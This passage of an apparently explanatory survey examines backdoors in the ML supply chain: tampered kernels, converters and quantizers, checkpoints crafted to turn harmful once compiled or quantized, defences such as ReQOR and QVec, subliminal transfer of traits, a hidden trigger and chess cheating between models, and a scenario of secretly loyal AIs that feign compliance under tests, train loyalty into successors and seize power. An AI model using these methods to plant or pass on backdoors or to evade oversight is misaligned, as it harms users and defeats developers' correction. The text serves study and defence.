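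A kernel has less information to work with than a model compiler. It receives blocks of numbers, usually with nothing to indicate which model they belong to or what the user typed. A tampered kernel would have to detect a trigger in those numbers after earlier operations had transformed it, then change its result enough to affect the model's final answer. Clifford and colleagues discuss a similar obstacle when they consider compiling each layer separately. An attacker could get around it by having each infected part pass the trigger to the next, but Clifford and colleagues didn't build such an attack.

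If such an attack worked, it would be difficult to discover. The source code, data, checkpoint and model graph would all be clean. A tester could compare the kernel's results with those of another library, but ordinary inputs wouldn't trigger the backdoor. The only trace would be in the library's executable, and cuBLAS users have no source code to compare that with.

A tampered kernel could also slightly alter the adjustments to the weights calculated during training. The weights would then contain the backdoor, as they do when the framework alters the loss. This is harder than tampering with the loss, because the kernel would have to steer training without information about the task.

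### Converters and quantizers

Researchers have shown that the kinds of changes a tampered converter or quantizer might make to a model do work, though they have usually made those changes by editing the model directly. Childress and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues replaced a few filters in a finished image classifier with a tiny hidden network. The backdoor worked more than 99% of the time and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. It required no training data, so a converter could add one using only the finished model.

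A converter could also leave the weights alone and add a branch to the graph, as ImpNet does. Many converters produce ONNX files, which store a model's graph and weights in a format that different tools can read. A reviewer can open such a file and look at the graph, but the survey cites a study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. Such a branch can also survive retraining. After Langford and colleagues reset all the weights and trained the model again on clean data, their backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with under 2% for a backdoor stored in the weights.

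An untampered converter should preserve every weight, so a short program could compare the weights before and after conversion. A second check would have to compare the computation graphs, which is harder because untampered converters often split or merge operations.

With a quantizer, even comparing the weights is inconclusive. Suppose the quantizer can store only multiples of 0.1. An honest one would normally round 0.24 to 0.2, but a dishonest one could choose 0.3. It could make similar choices for billions of weights, and each result would still look like a rounded version of the original. Choosing the farther value isn't proof of tampering, because some honest quantizers do it to compensate for rounding errors elsewhere. It would take an experiment to find out whether a dishonest quantizer could build a reliable backdoor in a large language model from these choices alone.

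Altered models can also leak information. Servers often process requests from several users in one batch, and the users' data should stay separate. Childress and colleagues describe work by Küchler and colleagues, who designed hidden branches that let one user read, overwrite or influence another user's result. Küchler's team also found 269 real ONNX models that leaked data between users by accident, because an operation used for quantizing computed a shared value for the whole batch. These accidental leaks suggest that a tampered tool could cause a similar leak and make it look like a mistake.

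### Backdoor warnings on Hugging Face

Childress and colleagues also claim that dishonest tools have already altered published models. They say the security company Protect AI found the first confirmed cases of backdoors that appeared during export to ONNX or TensorFlow format. But elsewhere in the survey they call the same findings only suspicious, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the hidden branches.

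Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) covers 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, and counts 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. This total includes everything the scanner looks for, such as files that can run arbitrary code when opened, which the company flags regardless of intent. The survey wrongly presents it as a count of backdoor-like branches. The report gives no separate figure for hidden branches. It announces that the scanner can now look for them in TensorFlow files as well as ONNX files, but does not mention a compiler or converter that inserted one.

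Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* explains that the warning label refers to a parallel path from a model's input to its output. It advises users to look at the graph and contact the model's creator, but doesn't identify a particular attack, trigger or tool.

Harmless models often contain paths that skip some of their layers, so a scanner that looks for parallel paths may raise false alarms. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* shows the same warning, marked "Suspicious", for a model in NVIDIA's own repository after a scan on 27 July 2026. An unusual but harmless design seems more likely than a backdoor, though the listing contains no evidence either way. Even a real backdoor in such a file wouldn't show that the converter had inserted it, because the uploader could have added it by hand.

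### A compromised version of PyTorch

Attackers have compromised machine-learning tools, however. In December 2022, people who installed a nightly build of PyTorch, a test version its developers release every day, could also receive a malicious package. The attacker had uploaded it to a public package collection under the name torchtriton, which PyTorch used for its version of Triton, a compiler that generates kernels. The package collected files and login keys from the user's machine and sent them to the attacker.

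The package took the place of a tool that produces the code for a model's calculations, so the attacker was well placed to alter models, but the known effect was theft. Childress and colleagues list the incident together with malicious models that appeared on Hugging Face in February 2024, which were dangerous files rather than tampered tools. The third item on their list is a set of backdoored models that the US government's TrojAI programme made to test detectors, so it isn't an incident.

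*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) is about malicious code that comes with a model and steals secrets when someone trains the model further on their own machine.

Attackers have a reason to prefer stealing login keys, which they can use or sell immediately. But theft is easier to notice, because the data has to leave the machine and may show up in network traffic logs. A tool that only changes a model's weights or compiled code doesn't need to send anything, so the same monitoring would miss it.

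## Can honest tools switch on a backdoor already hidden in the weights?

A tampered compiler or quantizer makes the model it processes harmful. An attacker can also leave the tools alone and hide a backdoor in the checkpoint instead. The published model behaves well during evaluation but becomes harmful when a user compiles or quantizes it with an unmodified tool.

Diverse double-compiling would correctly clear such a tool, because its executable matches its source code. The backdoor in sudo that Wheeler describes also came from an untampered compiler, but that compiler had a bug. The attacks on AI models don't need a bug, because they exploit rounding, which a model compiler can hardly avoid and which is the purpose of a quantizer.

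| | Dishonest converter, quantizer or model compiler | Crafted checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The tool | The weights that users download |
| Which models turn harmful | Potentially every model the tool processes | Only the attacker's model |
| Processing the checkpoint again with a clean copy of the tool | Removes the backdoor | Makes no difference |
| What a perfect audit of the tool finds | The tampering | Nothing, correctly |

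### Three kinds of equivalence

People who compile a model usually assume they get the same model, only faster. Chen and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings of "the same" for a classifier, which scores every possible answer and picks the one with the highest score.

| Kind of equivalence | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Semantic | The original and compiled models give every answer the same score, for every possible input |
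| Decision | Both models pick the same answer for every possible input |
| Observable decision | Both models pick the same answer for every input in a finite sample |

To see which of these hold in practice, Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip. They compared the models' outputs on 100 randomly chosen test images. The scores differed in all 18 combinations, so none of the compilers achieved semantic equivalence. But the differences were smaller than a millionth, and the chosen answers always matched.

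Developers can check only the third kind, because nobody can try every possible image. A successful check guarantees nothing about images outside the sample, and an attacker can choose one of those.

### How a rounding difference can change an answer

A compiler regroups additions and merges operations, which causes rounding differences. These normally have no effect on the model's answer. If a model scores "cat" at 9.1 and "dog" at 3.4, a change in the seventh decimal place will still leave "cat" with the higher score.

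But a neural network also contains many thresholds. After each layer, an activation function typically outputs the amount by which a value exceeds a threshold, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose the threshold is 5, and a picture produces 4.9999995 in the original model and 5.0000005 in the compiled one. The next layer then receives zero in the original and 0.0000005 in the compiled model. Later layers can multiply that number until it is large enough to determine the answer.

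In an ordinary model, such a coincidence would be rare and its effect would usually fade. Chen and colleagues trained models in which it happens reliably, but only when the picture contains a trigger and the model has been compiled. The later layers then turn the difference into the attacker's chosen answer.

### Results before and after compilation

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with the same three compilers and two kinds of hardware. The trigger was a small square patch in the corner of the picture. They also tried the method on two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, where the trigger was a few added words.

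| Task | Triggered inputs that got the attacker's answer before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in 10 categories | about 10% | 100% |
| Pictures in 100 categories | about 1% | 99.9–100% |
| Pictures in 200 categories | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% |
| Classifying computer programs | 1% | 99% |
| Rating Yelp reviews | 18–19% | 99% |

The rates before compilation are close to what guessing would produce. On ordinary pictures, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The backdoored models were up to three percentage points less accurate than comparable models without the backdoor, but a user who downloads one has no clean version to compare it with.

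Four backdoor detectors also failed to flag the published models. These models scored much like clean ones, while a model with a conventional backdoor stood out. The result is not very surprising, because Chen and colleagues ran the detectors only before compilation, when the trigger had no effect. Scanning the compiled model would be a fairer test but harder to run, because some detectors calculate how each part of the input affects the answer, and compiled models usually lack the functions for this.

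One possible defence is to train the downloaded model a little further before compiling it, which presumably shifts the carefully placed values away from their thresholds. In two of the ten-category models, this cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 24% and 18%. In a hundred-category model, the rate fell to 5%. All three rates were still above chance. The extra training also requires labelled data and computing time.

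Formal verification is less promising for now. Researchers have a method for proving that a limited set of compiler steps preserve a model's logic, but it checks for logical errors, and the compilers in these experiments made none.

### "Natural triggers" in popular models

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which nobody had prepared for an attack. They report finding "natural triggers" in 31 of them.

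They searched for these triggers by starting with ordinary photos and adjusting them until a model's two highest scores were so close that a rounding difference could change which one was higher. If the compiled model picked a different answer, they replaced the least important parts of the image with random values, as long as the answer still flipped at least 80% of the time. They called the remaining part of the image the trigger.

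This finding shows inconsistency, which the word "trigger" makes sound worse than it is. A search for images where the model rates two answers about equally will find some, and a different chip or software version might also change the answer for the same images. The answer flips only between those two options, so an attacker can't freely choose the outcome. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the triggers are relatively large, unlike the small patch in their deliberate attack. Anyone who controls that much of an image has easier ways to mislead a classifier.

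Further training didn't remove the near-ties either. In three smaller models that Chen and colleagues retrained, between 88 and 126 out of 1,000 inputs still yielded a natural trigger, as one would expect if near-ties are a normal feature of classifiers. The result matters to anyone who certifies a model before compiling it, because it shows that decision equivalence fails in widely used models. It is not evidence that anyone tampered with the models or the compiler.

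### Many weights, one stored value

A quantizer gives an attacker far more room than a compiler does, since it rounds nearly every weight much more coarsely. Take again a quantizer that can store only multiples of 0.1:

```
        0.15               0.2               0.25
---------[------------------|------------------)---------
 0.1 <--   every weight in here is stored as 0.2   --> 0.3
```

Suppose a harmful model has a weight of 0.24, which the quantizer stores as 0.2. Before publishing the model, the attacker can lower this weight to 0.17, and the quantizer will still store 0.2. One such change does very little, but the attacker can adjust billions of weights by training the model to behave well while keeping each weight within the range that the quantizer stores as the same value. An honest quantizer then produces the same file from the well-behaved model as it would from the harmful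 one.

Wider intervals give the attacker more freedom. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, found that the intervals in the language model Phi-2 were almost twice as wide as those in StarCoder 1B, because Phi-2 has more large weights. They could also create a bigger contrast between behaviour before and after quantization in Phi-2 than in StarCoder 1B.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea. If each of a model's d weights can move within its own interval without changing the quantized file, all the models that quantize to that file form a box in d dimensions. The paper proves that models in the same box can behave differently. A model's output changes continuously as a weight changes, so moving one influential weight within its interval changes the output but not the quantized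 file. Testing one model in the box therefore doesn't guarantee how the others, including the quantized model, behave.

### Language models that turn harmful when quantized

The earliest attacks of this kind targeted image classifiers. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes models that, once quantized, either become useless or start to respond to a trigger. Egashira and colleagues extended the method to language models in 2024. Their quantized models wrote insecure code, refused harmless requests, or mentioned McDonald's in unrelated answers.

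Their attack worked with three common quantization formats, one with 8 bits per weight and two with 4. The attacker works out the intervals for each format and keeps every weight where its intervals overlap, so a single checkpoint turns harmful in all three formats.

Many people who run models at home use another format, GGUF, whose quantizers are more complicated. These quantizers try several scales for each small block of weights and keep the one with the least error. Changing one weight can affect how its neighbours are rounded, so an attacker can't calculate exact intervals. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) estimated the intervals from the rounding errors instead. Some weights ended up with a different stored value, but enough stayed the same for the attack to work. One checkpoint could target nine GGUF variants, from about 2 to 6 bits per weight.

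| Model and formats | Measure | Original model | Attacker's model, full precision | Attacker's model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 3B, three formats | Code without detected security flaws | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| Phi-2, three formats | Code without detected security flaws | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |
| Gemma 2B, three formats | Harmless requests refused | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |
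| Gemma 2B, three formats | Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 65.9–74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nine GGUF variants | Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3–44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nine GGUF variants | Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nine GGUF variants | Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% |

In the three code-security tests, the attacker's full-precision model was safer than the original, so a careful buyer might prefer it. The benchmark scores people usually check after quantization do little to reveal the attack. In the McDonald's experiment, the 6-bit version of Llama scored 65.5% on a general-knowledge test, the same as at full precision, but mentioned McDonald's in more than half of its answers.

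Safety training didn't protect models either. In another GGUF experiment, four models trained to refuse harmful requests complied with at most 15% of them at full precision, but with 75% to 94% in their 4-bit versions.

The GGUF attack is especially practical because volunteers often quantize models and upload the smaller versions for others. In 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 models in the GGUF variants that Egashira and colleagues studied. An honest volunteer using an untampered quantizer could activate the backdoor and distribute the result without knowing it.

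### New attacks and defences in 2026

The 2025 method worked less well outside GGUF. With two other popular quantizers, HQQ and GPTQ, it still made a small model write insecure code, but the McDonald's attack had very little effect. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, May 2026) largely overcomes this limitation with a different approach. It describes the first attack that works consistently across several advanced quantizers, including GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF's I-quants.

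The attack relies on outliers, which are unusually large weights. A quantizer has to spread its few values over the whole range of a block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 0.7, the values might lie 0.1 apart. If the attacker makes that weight 100 times larger, the values lie 10 apart, and all the ordinary weights round to zero. The attacker can therefore predict which parts of the model the quantizer will set to zero.

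Attacks on the simpler formats have also become stronger. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) presents a new way to train harmful behaviour into a model and then remove it from the full-precision version. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared this attack with the 2024 method on Gemma 2 2B. After quantization, the model mentioned McDonald's in an average of 99% of answers with the newer attack and 38% with the older one.

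The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them. This pushes some weights out of their intervals, so they no longer round to the values the attacker chose. When Egashira and colleagues tried it on Phi-2 in 2024, the share of secure code from the 8-bit model rose from 18.5% to 97.5%. With a tenth of that noise, the share rose only to 32.6%. With ten times the original amount, the model's score on a programming test fell from 44% to 14%. The 2025 experiments showed that the best amount of noise varies between models, and a user who doesn't know what the backdoor does has no easy way to find the right amount.

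A defence called QVec treats the change from the original weights to the quantized ones as if it came from harmful training, and partly reverses it. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports that QVec cut mentions of the target word from over 80% of answers to about 0.07% without hurting benchmark scores. Seo and colleagues found the same protection, but general knowledge scores fell by 5 to 11 percentage points. They used one fixed setting for every model, which may explain part of the disagreement.

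Their own defence, ReQOR, feeds harmless prompts to the quantized model. At each layer, it compares the outputs of the full-precision and quantized weights for the same input. It then stores a small correction for the largest differences, and this correction runs alongside the quantized model.

Seo and colleagues tested the outlier attack in eight configurations. Its average success rate was zero at full precision and 68% after quantization. Adding noise left the success rate at 59%, QVec left it at 66%, and QuantGuard, which adjusts how individual weights are rounded, left it at 69%. ReQOR reduced it to 0.3%, or to 7% in a compact version.

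The full version of ReQOR reverses much of the size reduction from quantization, though. In another set of tests, it increased the average size of a quantized model from 2.8 to 4.9 gibibytes, while the compact version added only 0.1 gibibytes. ReQOR also uses the full-precision model as its standard of good behaviour, so it would preserve any ordinary backdoor that the model already had. Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade ReQOR. The older defences did well until a new kind of attack appeared, so the 0.3% figure may not hold against future attacks.

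### What a second honest tool can reveal

A second compiler exposes a trusting-trust attack because the source code doesn't contain the backdoor. A crafted checkpoint, however, already contains the harmful material when the tools receive it, much like the malicious source code in Wheeler's pop-up attack, so two tools can both work correctly and produce the same backdoor.

If two quantizers produce models that behave alike, both models may be harmless, or both quantizers may have activated the same attack. The checkpoints that worked with three or nine formats show that the second case is realistic. It can also happen with compilers. Chen and colleagues prepared one image classifier for ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor, and its trigger worked 100% of the time with all three compilers on both kinds of hardware.

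A second tool sometimes breaks the attack. Dardini and colleagues trained two translation models so that they would swap "enemy" and "ally" only after 8-bit quantization, when translating invented military messages from English into Ukrainian. They then tried three 4-bit formats that the attack hadn't targeted. In M2M100, the share of swapped terms fell from 86% to about 6% in all three. In NLLB, it fell from 84% to 5% in two formats but only to 46% in the third. Changing the training raised that 46% to 72%.

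These are single runs on models with little more than a billion weights, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. They still show that switching quantizers is an unreliable defence, because two formats with the same number of bits can give opposite results and a user can't know in advance which one the attacker targeted.

Comparing the model before and after quantization is more informative than comparing two quantizers. Both translation models swapped no terms at full precision but swapped most of them at 8 bits, so a tester who gave the same messages to both versions of either model would have noticed. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, since a tampered quantizer could produce the same change. Repeating the quantization with a clean copy of the same tool would help show whether the backdoor came from the weights or the quantizer.

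### Testing the finished model

The most direct precaution is to evaluate the model in the form people will use. Egashira and colleagues recommended this in 2024 to users and to sites such as Hugging Face, and noted that popular model-sharing sites were not doing it. According to Dardini and colleagues, testing the exact quantized models would have exposed the harmful behaviour in all their experiments.

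This works only if the tester measures the right behaviour. A general knowledge test won't reveal insecure code or swapped allies. The tester also needs the same compiler and the same kind of chip as the user. Chen and colleagues made one model whose trigger worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics chip, but no better than chance in the five other combinations of compiler and hardware. Someone who tested that model on an ordinary processor would have found nothing wrong, even if they knew the trigger.

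Testing works well against the language-model attacks because quantization itself is the trigger. Once the model is quantized, ordinary prompts are enough to expose the harmful behavior. The compiler attack also needs a patch in the image, so a tester faces the same problem as with ImpNet. The compiled models gave the expected answer to nearly every ordinary test image, so a tester with the right chip and compiler and thousands of photos would still have approved them.

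## Can tampering pass from one generation of AI tools to the next?

A developer who discovers a tampered quantizer can remove the backdoor by installing a clean copy and quantizing the checkpoint again. Thompson's compiler was harder to remove because developers used it to build its own replacement. According to Malka and colleagues, a tool can sustain such a loop if people trust a ready-made copy before anyone builds the tool from source code, that copy modifies the next one, and the next one goes on to do the same job. They applied these conditions to ordinary build tools, but not to ML tools.

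### Quantizers don't build quantizers

| Tool | What it works on | Do people trust a ready-made copy first? | Does it modify its successor? | Does the successor do the same job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizer | Weights | Usually | No | Yes, but it starts clean |
| Converter | Weights and model graphs | Usually | No | Yes, but it starts clean |
| Model compiler | Model graphs and weights | Usually | No | Yes, but it starts clean |
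| Framework | Training code, data and weights | Usually | No | Yes, but it starts clean |
| AI model | Text, program code, other models' answers | Yes | Increasingly | Often |

The first four tools fail the second condition. A quantizer reads and writes weights, and the next version of the quantizer never passes through the old one. The model compiler translates models, but most of its own code is in C++, which an ordinary C++ compiler has to translate. The same is true of the core of PyTorch. Much of the rest of PyTorch is in Python, which runs without this step, but the usual Python interpreter is itself a compiled C program.

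ML tools can therefore inherit tampering even though they can't reproduce it. A framework could take the place of the login program in Thompson's attack. A tampered C++ compiler would recognise the framework's source code and add a backdoor, such as the altered loss calculation that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated. Rebuilding the framework from clean source code with the same compiler would add the backdoor again.

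Frameworks change quickly, so the compiler's trigger might soon stop matching their source code, as Thompson's could have. A tampered strip doesn't depend on source code and could infect every new version, but it would have to find the right calculation in the machine code to alter a model. In both cases the tampering passes itself on through ordinary build tools, and DDC can expose it if the test covers those tools.

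### AI models that help build their successors

An AI model is different because it can work on almost anything that goes into the next model. It can write the training code, produce or select the training data, and grade the next model's answers during training. If the next model does the same work for the one after it, all three conditions hold.

AI already does much of this work at the leading companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Reports in June differed on the share at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, put it at 80% of production code, while The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over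 90 of its code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

Code is only part of the work of building AI models. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and collaborates with people on more than 90% of its research. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. A screening system checked each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. It made more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked over 21,000 actions. This figure doesn't show how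 many harmful actions the system missed, if any.

If a model writes a malicious line into the training code or adds openly harmful examples to the training data, a reviewer can find them. This attack would be serious, but unlike Thompson's, it would not survive a review of code and data. In a closer parallel, the tampering would have to spread through material that looks clean.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

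In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered a way that tampering could pass from one model to the next, which they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates data that has nothing to do with the trait. A "student" model trained on that data may then pick up the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

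1. Give the teacher a hidden instruction, such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train the student on these numbers, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

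The teacher and student were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves. The same method also worked for eagles and owls, but had no effect for dolphins.

A reviewer who read the numbers would see nothing about animals. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the signal can lie partly in how often each number appears. They replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, regardless of the prompt or the original order. In three small models from the Pythia family, this kept 40% to 92% of the effect. In the OLMo family, it kept only 5% to 36%, so the order or the match between prompt and answer must matter more there.

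### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues had an explanation for a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. Suppose a small change Δ to the weights turns the original model into the teacher. On some unrelated input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by roughly JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student still has the original weights. One training step towards the teacher's output, with step size η, changes them by about ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this step by the teacher's own change (the dot product) shows whether the two point the same way:

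Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. In practice it usually moves the student a little closer. The argument covers one small step, not a full training run, and can't be used to predict how strong the trait will become. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different J, and most of the gap between its output and the teacher's is unrelated to the trait, so the result no longer follows.

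The first experiments fitted this explanation. Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) extracted from each model an internal direction that pushes it towards a trait. This direction helped the model predict trait-influenced text it had written itself, but worked less reliably on text from another model. The signal apparently depends on how each model represents a trait.

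Tang and colleagues have since shown that a teacher model can pass a preference to a student model without a shared starting point. They trained thousands of students on number lists from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students | Largest gain |
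|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points | 44.8 points |
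| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

The gains are measured in percentage points of the probability that the student names the animal. The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect between different models. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's ability to predict ordinary text. Still, there was a gain of 61 points between models with different initial weights, so the earlier failures don't establish a rule.

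### A backdoor and a habit of cheating

A favourite animal is a harmless trait that a one-line instruction can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more worrying traits. They trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise, then had them continue lists of numbers. After training on about 90,000 of these lists, three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never answered in French on the other prompts. They had seen neither the trigger nor any French during this training.

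These students were trained on the lists and also on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the possible next tokens at each position, a common way of training one model on another. A student trained only on the lists needed 4.5 million of them and reached 17.0% at best. Dubiński and colleagues had also kept only the half of the lists most typical of the teacher. An attacker who controls the data could do the same, but a company using a model's output in good faith would have no reason to.

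In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers that didn't cheat cheated in at most 7.3%.

Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and say they haven't shown how much the effect matters in commercial training. Other experiments suggest that the effect is hard to control. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), summaries written by a teacher model that preferred whales passed on the preference almost 100% of the time, while a preference for giraffes didn't pass on at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had.

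Nief and colleagues found that the effect can also depend on the wording around the data. They trained students with the opening instruction "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI", and one group then named wolves in 97.9% of answers. When they changed the instruction to describe the same students as Qwen, the rate fell to 0.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, but this is too broad, since Tang and colleagues got the effect in a Pythia model while training all its weights.

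### A different source model as a partial safeguard

A company could take training data from a model unrelated to the one it is training, much as a DDC tester picks an unrelated compiler. This removes most of the effect when the data are lists of numbers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained another Qwen model on its answers to unrelated questions. The second model's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. The same method had almost no effect on Nemotron, a model from a different family, which scored 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron was able to learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

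The safeguard is weaker for other kinds of training. In one method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. Tang and colleagues removed all text that mentioned the relevant animal, but a preference for bears still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model. Part of the reason is that the probabilities can reveal the preference even if the word "bear" never appears. In related tests, leaving animal names out of the calculation sharply weakened the effect. Companies also use models to score whole answers. Those scores carry much less information than the probabilities, and these experiments didn't test them.

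Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model family to another. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes faithful paraphrases transmitting a preference even when their content contradicted it, and a keyword search would find nothing in them. A more sensitive search can help. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) compared the average meaning of suspect texts with that of clean ones to guess the topic of a hidden bias. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the texts and 0.46 when they didn't.

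Changing the source model also lacks DDC's most useful feature, which is that a mismatch alerts the tester. A company that switches to another model's data may avoid one hidden trait without learning that it was there, and may pick up another from the new source.

The starting weights also matter here. When a company trains an updated version of a model on the old version's output, the teacher and student share the same base. If the company instead starts its next model from new random weights, it gets some of the protection that data from an unrelated model would give, even when the data comes from its own older model.

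### Could a hidden loyalty pass to a model's successors?

In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered a deliberate version of this problem. Someone trains a model to secretly serve a particular person or group, and the model later helps build its successors and gives them the same loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises Davidson's 2026 version of the scenario, in which such models tamper with their own training process and eventually seize power for the person they serve.

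The forum post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains why an attacker might want a model to pass its loyalty to its successors. A loyal model that acts early risks discovery, so it would do better to behave normally until it has real influence and meanwhile build the same loyalty into the models that will replace it. Once a model can train its successor without help, the attacker doesn't have to do anything more.

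Researchers have demonstrated the first step on a small scale. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, people can already train secret loyalties into open models without tests of the models' answers detecting them. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a conditional behaviour can pass from a teacher model to a student through clean-looking data. But the researchers set up that transfer themselves, the teacher didn't try to influence anyone, and each experiment stopped after one student. It is conjecture that a model would decide to pass on a loyalty, manage it without its developers noticing, and leave its successor able and willing to do the same. The last part also requires models that can run AI research alone, which Claude was not doing in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

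A similar problem could arise without an attacker. Anthropic has warned that if AI systems come to build their successors entirely, rare cases of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions) could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as quoted by The Decoder.

### What could break the chain

Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor perfectly, but subliminal learning loses much of the trait each time. The French backdoor's rate fell from 95.5% in the teachers to 23.5% in their students, about a quarter of the original. If every later generation kept the same fraction, the rate would be about 6% in the next and 1.4% in the one after. Nobody has measured this, and a strong trait may fade more slowly than a weak one.

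Tang and colleagues found another obstacle when they compared checkpoints from different stages of training. Some were good at passing on a preference but poor at acquiring one, and others were the reverse, whereas a chain needs every generation to be good at both.

Further training can also remove a loyalty. In the forum post's example, an attacker adds one in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The loyalty then has to survive three months of legitimate training, so the attacker must also teach the model to resist correction, perhaps by pretending to comply when it suspects a test. Adding the loyalty at the end would be easier, but it would still have to survive the updates companies make after release. Training in a loyalty might also have side effects. Models trained on insecure code have become malicious in many unrelated ways, and a loyal model that did so would attract attention.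 According to the post, this probably wouldn't stop an attacker, because two experiments with trained-in loyalties found no such effect.

New data, a new architecture or new random weights would probably weaken anything that passes by accident. They are less of an obstacle to a capable model that passes something on deliberately. Thompson's code could only match exact lines of text, whereas a model that reads the new training code can work out what has changed. It could also write openly harmful training examples, which should work better than number lists, but a reviewer could find those examples and any changes to the code.

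That reviewer may well be another AI model. The forum post suggests using models from several companies to check each other's work, because one attacker is unlikely to have compromised all of them. It also says that one company will probably pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no comparable model to do the checking.

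## Can a model be rebuilt with other tools and compared bit for bit?

Using one AI model to check another works only if the checker hasn't been tampered with. Diverse double-compiling doesn't require trusting the suspect compiler, because the tester rebuilds it with other tools and compares the bytes. In principle, a tester could do the same with an AI model by retraining it from its published recipe, using a framework built with a trusted compiler.

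### Wheeler's steps applied to a model

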